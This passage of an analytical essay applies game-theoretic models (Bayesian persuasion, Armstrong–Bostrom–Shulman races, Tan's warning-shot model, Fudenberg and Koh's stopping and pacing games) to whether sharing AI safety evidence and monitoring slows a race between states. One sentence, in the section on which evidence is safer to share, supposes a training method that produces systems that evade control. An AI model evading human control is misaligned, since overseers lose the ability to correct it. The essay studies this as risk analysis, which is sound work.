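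Secret retesting would spoil this arrangement for the sender too. Suppose an unsafe system has an independent two-thirds chance of passing each run of the lenient test, and the state can run the test twice and show the better result. Eight in nine unsafe systems would then pass at least once. The rival's estimate that the system is safe, given a pass, would fall to 43%, and it would stop cooperating altogether. So even a state that prefers a lenient test has a selfish reason to prove that it ran the test only once.

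This may take less commitment than the theory assumes. Ali and colleagues describe a variant from Kamenica and Gentzkow's own paper in which the sender does not yet know the truth. It chooses a test publicly, sees the result privately and discloses as much of the result as it likes. The sender does as well as it would with a binding rule, because the receiver knows the test took place. In the example, the rival would read silence as a failed test.

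*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender that chooses which experiment's result to disclose. The receiver allows for this selection, so it reaches the same beliefs as it would under a binding rule. But this works only if the receiver correctly anticipates how the sender selects, and a rival that doesn't know whether a state ran one test or ten is far from being able to do that.

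A government often knows a good deal about its system before it decides what to publish. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work out when such an informed sender would gain from a binding rule. Their example of a seller who can sell a buyer nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on translates easily to safety scores. Suppose a system's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The rival offers full cooperation if it expects a score of at least 75, limited cooperation from 50 to 75, and none below 50. The government may make any true statement about its score, however vague.

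If limited cooperation is worth nothing to the state, its best rule is to say only whether its score is above 50. Scores above 50 average 75, which is enough for full cooperation, so the rival gives full cooperation half the time. If the rival knew every score, it would cooperate fully only a quarter of the time. The state would follow this rule even without a penalty for breaking it. With a score of 60, it gets more cooperation than it would by revealing the exact score. With a 90, it gains nothing by revealing the exact score, and with a 40, it cannot truthfully claim to be above 50.

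The result changes if limited cooperation is worth 0.6 to the state and full cooperation is worth 1. The best rule would now put every score from about 17 to 83 into one group, which gets limited cooperation. A few lower scores join the top group, whose average is high enough to include them. A state that turned out to have a score of 80 would get 0.6 by following the rule and 1 by showing its score, so it would break the rule unless something bound it. Without a binding rule, the state does best by ending the middle group at 75, which lowers its average payoff from 0.6125 to 0.609, a loss of only about half a percent.

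At a value of 0.5, the middle group under the best rule ends at about 69. No score in that group could secure full cooperation by itself, so a binding rule adds nothing. More generally, Shishkin and colleagues find that verifiable disclosure is as good for the sender as a binding rule when the sender values the highest response sufficiently more than the intermediate ones. They credit Titova and Zhang's *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) with showing that when the receiver has only two possible responses, such as halting or continuing, the sender can achieve its best outcome by disclosure alone, for the standard kind of optimal rule.

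These comparisons all use the outcome that suits the sender best. The same games also have an equilibrium in which the rival treats "above 50" as meaning exactly 50, as Grossman's buyers would, so the state has to reveal any good score in full. The rival prefers that outcome, and the theory doesn't determine which one two governments would reach. A binding rule would help the sender by removing the rival's grounds for such a harsh reading. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* shows that enforceable promises to pay can replace a binding disclosure rule, but rival states lack that enforcement.

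### When a believed warning fails to slow a race

A rival would believe the warning from an accident that everybody can see, because no government chose to reveal it. Writers on AI safety call a limited disaster of this kind a warning shot. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning shot probably would not bring states to cooperate and might speed up the race, although many of those writers expect cooperation.

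In Tan's model, two states are racing to deploy AGI. It is worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The two payoffs are

Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Deploying second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

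The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which one a state prefers. A state does better by going first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is. Let *V* be 40, *I* be 10, π be one half and *S* be zero. The last column of the table adds an outcome that is not in Tan's comparison.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | State deploys first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
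|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −40 | −50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −490 | −500 | 0 |

Going first is better by 10 in both rows, so a state would still go first if warned that the disaster would be ten times as bad. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases like these, in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

A warning can even make things worse if each state thinks itself the more careful one. Suppose a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.5 but its rival's only with probability 0.4. The advantage of going first is then 20 if the loss from a disaster is 100, and 110 if the loss is 1,000. A state that fears the disaster more is therefore more eager to keep the technology out of its rival's hands. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies, and notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated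 in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of the danger. That history is consistent with the model, but it is equally consistent with the two governments not having believed the researchers.

The result concerns how bad a disaster would be, but evidence from safety tests usually concerns how likely one is, and that probability does not cancel out. If a warning lowers π from 0.5 to 0.2 for both states, *V* has to exceed 50 instead of 20 for going first to be worthwhile. A state with a prize of 40 would then rather let its rival go first, because it no longer expects to win much. With a larger prize, such as a *V* of 400, it would still go first despite the warning.

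Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes a less absolute case for the same worry. Each laboratory in Gan's model considers the danger but counts only its own share of the risk that its speed creates, and it gains by arriving first. In an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% if a common rule sets their pace. If they race but each must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance is about 54%. A warning that was believed could therefore help even if nobody slowed down, provided it led to more safety work. The inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real risk.

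Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Gan also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh whose result is the opposite of Tan's. In their model, a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out.

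Tan's conclusion depends heavily on assumptions about the payoffs. If the second state could expect a quarter of the prize, going first in the example would be worthwhile only if *V* exceeded 40 instead of 20. An equal split would remove the incentive to go first. In the model, the disaster harms both states equally, but an accident might do more harm in the country where it began. An extra loss of 20 for the state that deployed the system would also raise the threshold to 40.

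For warnings, the most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Tan defends it by distinguishing a race already under way from the situation Abraham and colleagues modelled, in which both countries can still choose whether to race. But a government may not know which situation it is in. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys if the state waits, and take the value of neither deploying as zero. Waiting is then worth −50*q* when a disaster costs 100 and −500*q* when it costs 1,000. If the two systems are equally safe, waiting beats going first when *q* is below 80% in the first case and below 98% in the second. For a state that thinks it is the safer developer, these thresholds are about 67% and 82%. The cost of disaster cancels out only when the state is certain that its rival will deploy. With equally safe systems, a state that was 95% sure its rival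 would deploy would go first at the lower cost and wait at the higher one.

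## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race safer?

A government deciding whether to deploy a dangerous technology or wait has to guess how close its rival is to deploying first. If it could see the rival's progress, it would not take risks to beat a competitor that was far behind. But it might also discover that the race was close, which would give it a reason to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models competing AI teams, found that the danger tends to grow as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

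### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, each competitor starts with a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its performance is *x* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The competitor with the best performance wins and builds the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

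A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both. At an enmity of 0, a state doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The examples below use an enmity of 0.9, so a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1.

Suppose two states have capabilities of 1.45 and 1, and both know it. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − 0.45, which is also its payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is 0.1*s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* is 0.5, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake. The chance of disaster is therefore 50%.

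The leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk. If the states are equally capable, each undercuts the other on safety until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain.

If each state knows only its own capability, cutting safety helps it beat rivals that would otherwise have finished just ahead of it, but adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway. A weak state would seldom have won anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. If all capabilities within a range are equally likely, a state's best level of safety is *x*/1.9, up to a maximum of 1.

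Knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer when the two states' capabilities are far apart, and more dangerous when they are close. Two states that both have a capability of 1.9 will each be completely safe if neither knows the other's capability, and will certainly cause a disaster if both do. When the capabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the stronger state chooses a safety level of 50% if it doesn't know how weak its rival is, and 100% if it does.

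The average effect of knowing a rival's capabilities depends on how widely capabilities vary. The table shows the average chance of disaster for two states, calculated from the strategies in the model, when each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to the maximum shown.

| Maximum capability | States know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
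| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

When each state knows only its own capability, the risk is high only if both are weak, because a strong state wins and is careful. When capabilities are public, two strong states can also be dangerous if they are closely matched. Raising the maximum capability from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private, but only to about half when they are public.

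States are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because neither has reason to think it is weak and must take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Governments can't return to that ignorance once their laboratories have made progress.

Strong states lose the most from openness. If the maximum capability is 2, a state with a capability of 1.9 can expect a payoff of about 0.96 when capabilities are private and 0.73 when they are public. It is very likely to win in both cases, but openness forces it to cut safety whenever its rival is close behind. The state with the most impressive results may therefore be the least willing to agree to an exchange.

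### When a small lead is not decisive

A state with even a tiny advantage in performance is certain to win in this model. Real research depends partly on luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for that. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the performance levels of two states, the first wins with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))]

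Here *m* is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning the race. When *m* is zero, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its performance. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 62% when it is 5 and 73% when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the best performer always wins.

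States gain less from cutting safety when the result depends more on luck. If two equally capable states know they are equal, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity (*e*) of 0.9, they choose complete safety when *m* is 2, but 44% when *m* is 5 and 22% when *m* is 10. The next table extends the calculation to states that know their capabilities differ.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster when *m* = 2 | When *m* = 5 | When the best performer always wins |
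|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 15% | 0% |

Learning that a rival is close does great harm only in the last two columns. In the *m* = 2 column, a wider gap slightly increases the danger, because the laggard cuts back somewhat on safety and sometimes wins by luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared public and private information across the whole range of capabilities, using an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. Public information was more dangerous when *m* was above about 6, and private information was more dangerous below that. As *m* falls and luck becomes more important, rivals that know they have similar capabilities quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, and the weak, careless ones among them start to win more often.

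The crossover is not always at 6. With the same enmity and range of capabilities, the most decisive race, in which the best performer always wins, would have a risk of about 49% in both settings, so openness would make little difference. With a maximum capability of 2, openness would add 8 percentage points to the risk.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, according to the paper, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was hard to know whether extra effort would bring a bomb closer. By 1942, the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately. The model implies that rivals should compare capabilities early, before they know how to turn an advantage into victory, but governments may see little reason to negotiate about a technology that might never work.

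Both models described so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a laboratory can also have an accident while losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which safety depends on both sides' precautions. They call this safety sharing, although no knowledge is shared. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because some of the benefit goes to its rival. If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, the maximum is 1.44 and the best performer always wins, the risk of disaster is 20% when only the winner's precautions matter and 56% when both sides' precautions matter equally.

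### Laggards that gamble

A state that learns it is far behind may keep competing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can see each other's progress. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. The paper finds that a laggard waits until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if the laggard isn't very capable. A capable and highly hostile laggard cuts corners instead, and the danger falls if it catches up.

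A simplified example shows why. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it rushes out its current version, it has a 9% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. It values a victory at 0, a disaster at −1 and a defeat at minus its level of enmity. When enmity is 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and rushing −0.83, so the laggard rushes. When enmity is 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and rushing −0.51, so it waits. A hostile laggard that caught up could match its earlier performance with a version it understood better, so catching up can make it safer.

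In the same example, sharing safety knowledge can backfire. Suppose the leader gives the laggard a technique that lowers its chance of disaster from 11% to 8%. When enmity is 0.5, rushing becomes slightly better than waiting (−0.495 against −0.5). The laggard now deploys a system it would have held back, so the risk from its deployment rises from zero to 8%. This is risk compensation, the tendency to behave less carefully when an activity becomes safer. When enmity is 0.9, the laggard would have rushed anyway, so the technique reduces the risk from 11% to 8%.

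Stafford and colleagues find this pattern in their full model too. They suggest researchers should sometimes delay sharing small safety improvements until they can offer much larger ones. That advice is hard to apply because a researcher would need to know whether a rival was already prepared to deploy. It also concerns techniques that make a system safer, not warnings about unnoticed dangers, which make deployment look less attractive.

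There is some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-person race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and less likely when they were ahead.

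The evidence about race position is weak. The data supported neither of the researchers' two planned hypotheses, which were about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it, and the researchers found these patterns afterwards in exploratory analyses. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The effect of the opponent's last choice was stronger, which suggests that evidence of a rival's recklessness may make others more reckless too. But the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a shared danger.

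### The missile gap, Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, which they classify by whether capabilities were public and how far the laggard was from a capable leader.

| Case | Information | Gap | Risk, in the paper's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-American missile race | Private | Large | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
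| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| South African nuclear programme | Private | Small | Low |

In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He was bluffing, but the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles as early as 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took risks because it thought it was behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

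Khrushchev couldn't have proved his boast, because it was false. Accurate evidence might have calmed the United States, but the Soviet Union had a reason to hide it. Disclosure would have shown that the Soviet Union was behind and ended whatever influence it had gained from the bluff.

The model also fits events after 1961 poorly. A leader that knows its rival is far behind should relax, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Orders placed before 1961 may explain part of the increase, though most of it came after the United States learned that it was ahead. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully either side handled them, which is what the model is meant to explain.

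The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but had underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. He did so after the launch, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that this public demonstration set off a race between two states that were close in capability.

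This case supports the claim that demonstrating a capability can speed up a rival. It is weaker evidence that the small gap was the reason, because the Americans had also just been publicly humiliated. Sputnik and the missile race involved the same two states, the same month and the same broad field of rocketry, so it is hard to be confident that information was private and the gap large in one case, while information was public and the gap small in the other.

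South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, assembling its first in 1979 and five more by 1990. The paper argues that secrecy avoided a race, because rivals did not know how far behind they were. But South Africa hid its programme mainly to avoid isolation or retaliation, and it was not competing with the superpowers to be first. Its secrecy also did not fully reassure other states. It refused international inspections of its reactors, and the United States became suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. The case shows that concealment can prevent a strong reaction, but it does not show that ignorance made anyone more careful with a dangerous technology.

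In the treaty case, most states that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. The paper attributes this partly to the wide and well-known gap between them and the nuclear powers. But those states also received civilian nuclear technology and faced the threat of retaliation, so knowledge of the gap cannot fully explain their choice.

The race for the atomic bomb better shows how information about a distant rival could have helped. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and the paper quotes Albert Einstein as writing later that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But wartime Germany had no reason to provide that evidence, and the Allies would have had little reason to trust it. The project also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to the nuclear analyst Daniel Ellsberg,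 whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

### Why a leader might publish early and go quiet later

The models compare races with private capabilities to races with public ones, but they leave out a competitor's choice of which results to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) studies that choice for two firms working on a two-stage project. Neither firm knows whether the first stage is possible, and each pays to keep trying. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose its solution and claim a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. Or the firm can keep the solution secret and work on the second stage alone.

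In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, firms disclose early successes, hide later ones and eventually quit if they have no success. A firm that succeeds early discloses because its rival has plenty of time to find the same solution and claim half the reward. The longer both firms go without success, the more they doubt that the first stage is possible. A firm that succeeds late hides its success because its rival may be about to quit, and disclosure would persuade the rival to stay.

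In one numerical example, firms disclose any success before time 0.103, hide any success between 0.103 and 0.294, and quit at 0.294. If research costs a quarter as much, firms keep trying for longer, so they start hiding successes at 1.346 and quit at 1.537. The period of hiding lasts about 0.19 in both cases.

For states, this means that a rival's silence could indicate either failure or an important success, and that success becomes a possible explanation just when disclosure would matter most. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that American scientists at first published important results on nuclear fission but began to conceal them around 1940, as the prospect of a bomb became more real. Those scientists feared helping Germany build a bomb, whereas a firm in Song and Zhao's model hopes its rival will give up because the project looks impossible. The model does not include accidents, so it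 cannot show whether concealment makes a race safer.

Other leaders use disclosure to discourage competitors. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008) describes how a leading firm can deter a follower by publishing interim results. In another equilibrium, the leader deters the follower by publishing nothing, because the follower takes silence to mean that the leader is strong. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) studies leaders that announce pending patent applications for a similar purpose. A state that receives a rival's capability results should therefore consider whether the rival shared them to make it give up.

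### Which evidence is safer to share?

The safest evidence to share is usually about a danger that any state's system might have, such as a finding that a common training method produces systems that evade control. Such evidence can raise both sides' estimate of the danger without showing which side is ahead. The main exception, from Tan's model, arises when a state is certain its rival will deploy and fears the rival's system more than its own.

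In a decisive race between hostile states, evidence of a state's own caution can be much riskier for the sender, because it can show a rival that it is able to overtake. If the leader in the earlier example, with a capability of 1.45 to the laggard's 1, commits to complete safety and proves it, its performance is only 0.45. The laggard can then win by setting its own safety just below 55%. Winning this way is worth about 0.55 to the laggard, compared with 0.1 if it lets the leader win. The leader's payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.055.

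Safety results can also reveal capability. When states know only their own capability, the model's formula for safety is *x*/1.9, where *x* is the state's capability. A rival that knows the formula and sees a safety level of 50% can work out that the state's capability is 0.95. If the rival's own capability is about the same, it now knows that the race is close. If the state is completely safe, the rival learns only that its capability is at least 1.9.

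Real safety evidence would not reveal capability so exactly, because it also depends on how much a state's leaders fear accidents, how well its laboratories are run, and how difficult the tests are. But it would still reveal a lot whenever a tester has to describe what a system can do to explain why it is safe. For example, describing a safety method that works only on very advanced systems would reveal that the state has such a system.

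Direct evidence of capability is safest to share when the race is not very decisive, or when the gap is too wide for the laggard to gamble. But states usually don't know how wide the gap is until they have exchanged the evidence. They could agree to make an announcement only if the gap is wide, though both would then infer from silence that it was narrow. Sharing details of how a system works is even more dangerous, because it could give a reason to gamble to a laggard that had no hope of winning.

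Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a trade in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology. They find that when the prize is large, this trade can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is of certain sizes. The states in their model can respond to each other's behaviour, whereas those in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu choose their level of safety only once. Gan reports that secrecy causes a further problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rivals can watch and respond over time, because hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace.

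## Can disclosure sustain restraint when nobody is bound?

In most of the models so far, each state chooses only once. A real race lasts for years, so a state may hold back because racing could provoke its rival into racing too. In the earlier example, joint restraint was worth 4 to each state, racing alone 5 and joint racing 3. If the states receive these amounts every year, a state that abandons restraint gains 1 a year until its rival notices and races too, and loses 1 a year after that. If states value each year's payoff at 90% of the same payoff a year earlier, cheating leaves a state better off only when its rival takes seven years or more to notice.

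If one state resumes racing, its rival can punish it by doing the same, so the states need no court. Whether this threat works depends on the detection lag, the time between a state's change of behaviour and its rival's discovery of it. Disclosure can shorten that lag. But the threat won't deter a state that can win outright before its rival finds out, as each of Fearon's gunslingers could.

Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh add a shared disaster risk to this reasoning. Both concern competing firms, but a footnote in each suggests the model may also apply to the United States and China. The worked examples below apply the models to states, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

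### A race that each side can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competitors that advance at the same steady speed until each stops for good. While either is still advancing, both face a yearly chance of a disaster that wipes out all their future benefits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and each continues to benefit from what it has built. A competitor's benefits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

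In a numerical example, each year of a state's own progress raises its benefits at a rate of 30%, and each year of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 20%. The hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles every two years. A state whose rival has already stopped gains 30% a year by carrying on, so it stops when the hazard reaches 30%, after about 5.2 years. If both states are still racing then, either can stop knowing that its rival will see this, make the same calculation and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each side sees the other's stop at once, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium, even if neither has promised anything.

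However, the ceiling is far from safe. When both states advance, each gains 30% a year from its own progress and loses 20% from its rival's, for a net gain of only 10%. They would therefore do best to stop together after two years, when the hazard reaches 10% and the accumulated chance of a disaster is 13%. By the ceiling, at 5.2 years, that chance is 51%. In this model, a binding agreement could hold both states to two years but observation could not, because a state that saw its rival stop then would gain by continuing alone for another three years.

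This gap arises partly because neither side can restart after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping were reversible, the threat of resuming could keep competitors to an earlier and better stopping point. Similar threats could also keep a race going beyond the ceiling.

They also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped, as might happen if existing systems stayed in use. Stopping then prevents only the additional risk from further progress. If another year's work would add 9 percentage points to the permanent yearly hazard, a state that discounts the future at 20% a year stops when the existing hazard is 5% but carries on when it is 20%, because it then expects a shorter future and has less to protect. Evidence that existing systems are dangerous could therefore prolong a race, while evidence that the next ones will be much worse could end it.

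### When each side waits for the other

In practice, it takes time to confirm that a rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side learns that the other has stopped after a random delay. Until the rival learns this, the side that stopped first falls behind and remains exposed to any disaster the rival causes.

In the same example, suppose the hazard has reached 40% a year and stays there, with the future again discounted at 20%. If the detection lag averages more than five years, there is an equilibrium in which neither state ever stops, and disaster is then certain to happen eventually. If the lag is shorter, both states eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

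This waiting cannot last long when detection is fast. A shorter lag reduces the advantage of stopping second, but each extra month of joint racing harms both sides as much as before. By the paper's formula, the states overshoot the ceiling by an average of at most 1.6 years when the lag averages a month, about ten weeks when it averages a week, and nine days when it averages a day.

So far each side has known that the other would stop if stopping paid. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for the fear that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. They measure trust by the probability that the rival is rational and not of this kind. The results fall into three zones:

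- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a state that stops will probably find that its rival does not.
- With medium trust, rational states may all stop at once, but it is also an equilibrium for them never to stop.
- With high trust, a state will stop first if its rival seems likely to hold out. Two rational states could still race forever, but the highest possible chance of this falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

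Faster detection does not help in every zone, because it also means a state loses less by racing until its rival has visibly stopped. The table continues the example with trust at 50%. Each figure is the average value of a choice to a state, as a multiple of its current yearly benefits. The first two choices assume that a rational rival stops now, as both sides expect. The last two assume that a rational rival races until it sees the state stop.

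| Average detection lag | Stop now, as expected | Race until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.13 | 3.11 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 2 years | 3.13 | 3.19 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 1 year | 3.13 | 3.31 | 2.29 | 2.00 |

With a three-year lag, stopping together is narrowly an equilibrium, because a state that waited for proof would be in danger for too long to make waiting worthwhile. With a two-year lag, waiting for proof is the better choice, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first is still slightly worse than racing forever, so neither state stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag is about 1.9 years or less. With a one-year lag, the chance that two rational states race forever is at most 32%, and with a one-month lag it is at most 7%.

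A modest improvement in monitoring could thus do harm if it gave governments a reason to wait for confirmation but not the confidence to move first. More trust would remove the problem. If trust in the example is 60% instead of 50%, no lag of five years or less puts the states in the zone where disaster is certain. Among governments, the rival that never stops might be rational but unconvinced that the technology is dangerous. Safety evidence that both sides have checked would make such disbelief less likely, so it may be worth sharing before they begin monitoring each other more closely.

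### Keeping pace with safety research

A government that pauses a programme can usually restart it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two competitors who can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at its own steady rate. There is no danger while both competitors stay at or below it. If either goes above it, both face a hazard that continues, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. Racing means advancing at full speed, and pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

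In this example, capability is measured in years of full-speed work, and the threshold rises half as fast as a racing state's capability. As before, a state's own progress raises its benefits at a rate of 30%, and its rival's progress lowers them at 20%. Each state's benefits therefore grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. If the yearly hazard is below 5%, it doesn't outweigh the extra growth from racing, and both states do better if both race than if both pace.

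No amount of transparency sustains pacing below that level. A treaty wouldn't help either, because neither state would want to sign it. People in other countries might badly want a treaty, but the two states' payoffs don't include anyone else's losses.

A second cutoff comes from asking what a state could gain if its rival went on pacing and never reacted. Racing would speed up its own progress by half a unit a year, which is worth half of 30%, or 15%. If the hazard is at least 15% a year, racing isn't worthwhile even for a state that expects never to be caught. In general, with own-progress gain α, rival-progress loss β and safety speed *g*, the two cutoffs are

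Lower: (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Upper: (1 − *g*)α

If the hazard grows as capability rises further above the threshold, these cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

Between the cutoffs, both states prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would gain by racing if its rival took long enough to find out. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag between developing a system in private and deploying it, when the rival first sees it. Each state paces until it sees something inconsistent with pacing by the other, then races forever. If the lag is four years, a state that cheats builds a lead worth two years of full-speed work before its rival reacts, and the rival never closes that gap.

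The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing still holds, for a constant hazard and a discount rate of 20% a year.

| Yearly hazard from racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 4% | Pacing never holds |
| 6% | 0.7 years |
| 8% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years |
| 12% | 6.8 years |
| 14% | 13.1 years |
| 15% or more | Pacing holds at any lag |

States that care less about the future need faster detection. At a discount rate of 30%, the limit on detection time for a 10% hazard falls from 4.1 years to 2.6. The rule for the middle rows also requires the hazard to stay below 15%, however far capability gets ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh do not settle what happens when the effective hazard is below the upper cutoff but the actual hazard can rise above it.

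The table shows when pacing is possible, but even then it may not happen. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag in the table, because a state that slows down alone loses ground and gets nothing in return. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with no lag, a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough to keep the leader racing.

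### Which disclosures would help?

In this model, safety evidence changes the states' estimates of the hazard, while evidence of conduct shortens the lag before each state learns of the other's new systems. At an estimated hazard of 3%, no monitoring could sustain restraint. If shared tests raise both states' estimates to 8%, restraint becomes possible with a lag of up to 2.2 years. A state that let its rival learn of new systems within months would then have no incentive to cheat, but the same openness would achieve nothing at 3%.

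Sharing a safety technique can help or harm, depending on what the technique does. One that cut the hazard of racing from 10% to 4% would end pacing, which had carried no risk. The states would then accept a 4% hazard every year, or a 33% chance of disaster over a decade. Research that made the threshold rise faster would instead help sustain pacing. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%, and a 10% hazard would sustain pacing at any lag.

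To restrain themselves, two equal states already above the threshold would have to pause and live with the danger until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 10% and no detection lag, they would do this only if the pause were shorter than about 2.3 years, and would otherwise race. Warnings that arrive when capability is already far ahead of safety may therefore fail to prevent a race even if both governments believe them.

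A leader faces a harder choice, because pacing in this model means letting its rival catch up. In the same example, a leader at the threshold would pace if its lead were worth less than about two years of full-speed work, and would keep racing if its lead were larger. Evidence about capabilities could change that decision if the leader had overestimated its lead, though a laggard that wanted to be left alone might prefer not to correct the mistake.

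Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as the research nonprofit METR that would track a firm's work from the inside. A rival can more easily tell when a state has broken a commitment to disclose than when it has broken a commitment to hold back. If a government expels the evaluators, the rival knows at once that something has changed and can respond before any new system appears. But the government might have had an honest security reason for expelling them, and a rival that always responded by racing would punish it anyway.

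The model leaves out accidents during hidden work inside a laboratory, because its systems create no risk until a firm deploys them. If undeployed systems can also cause disasters, evaluators would be useful for more than detecting a race.

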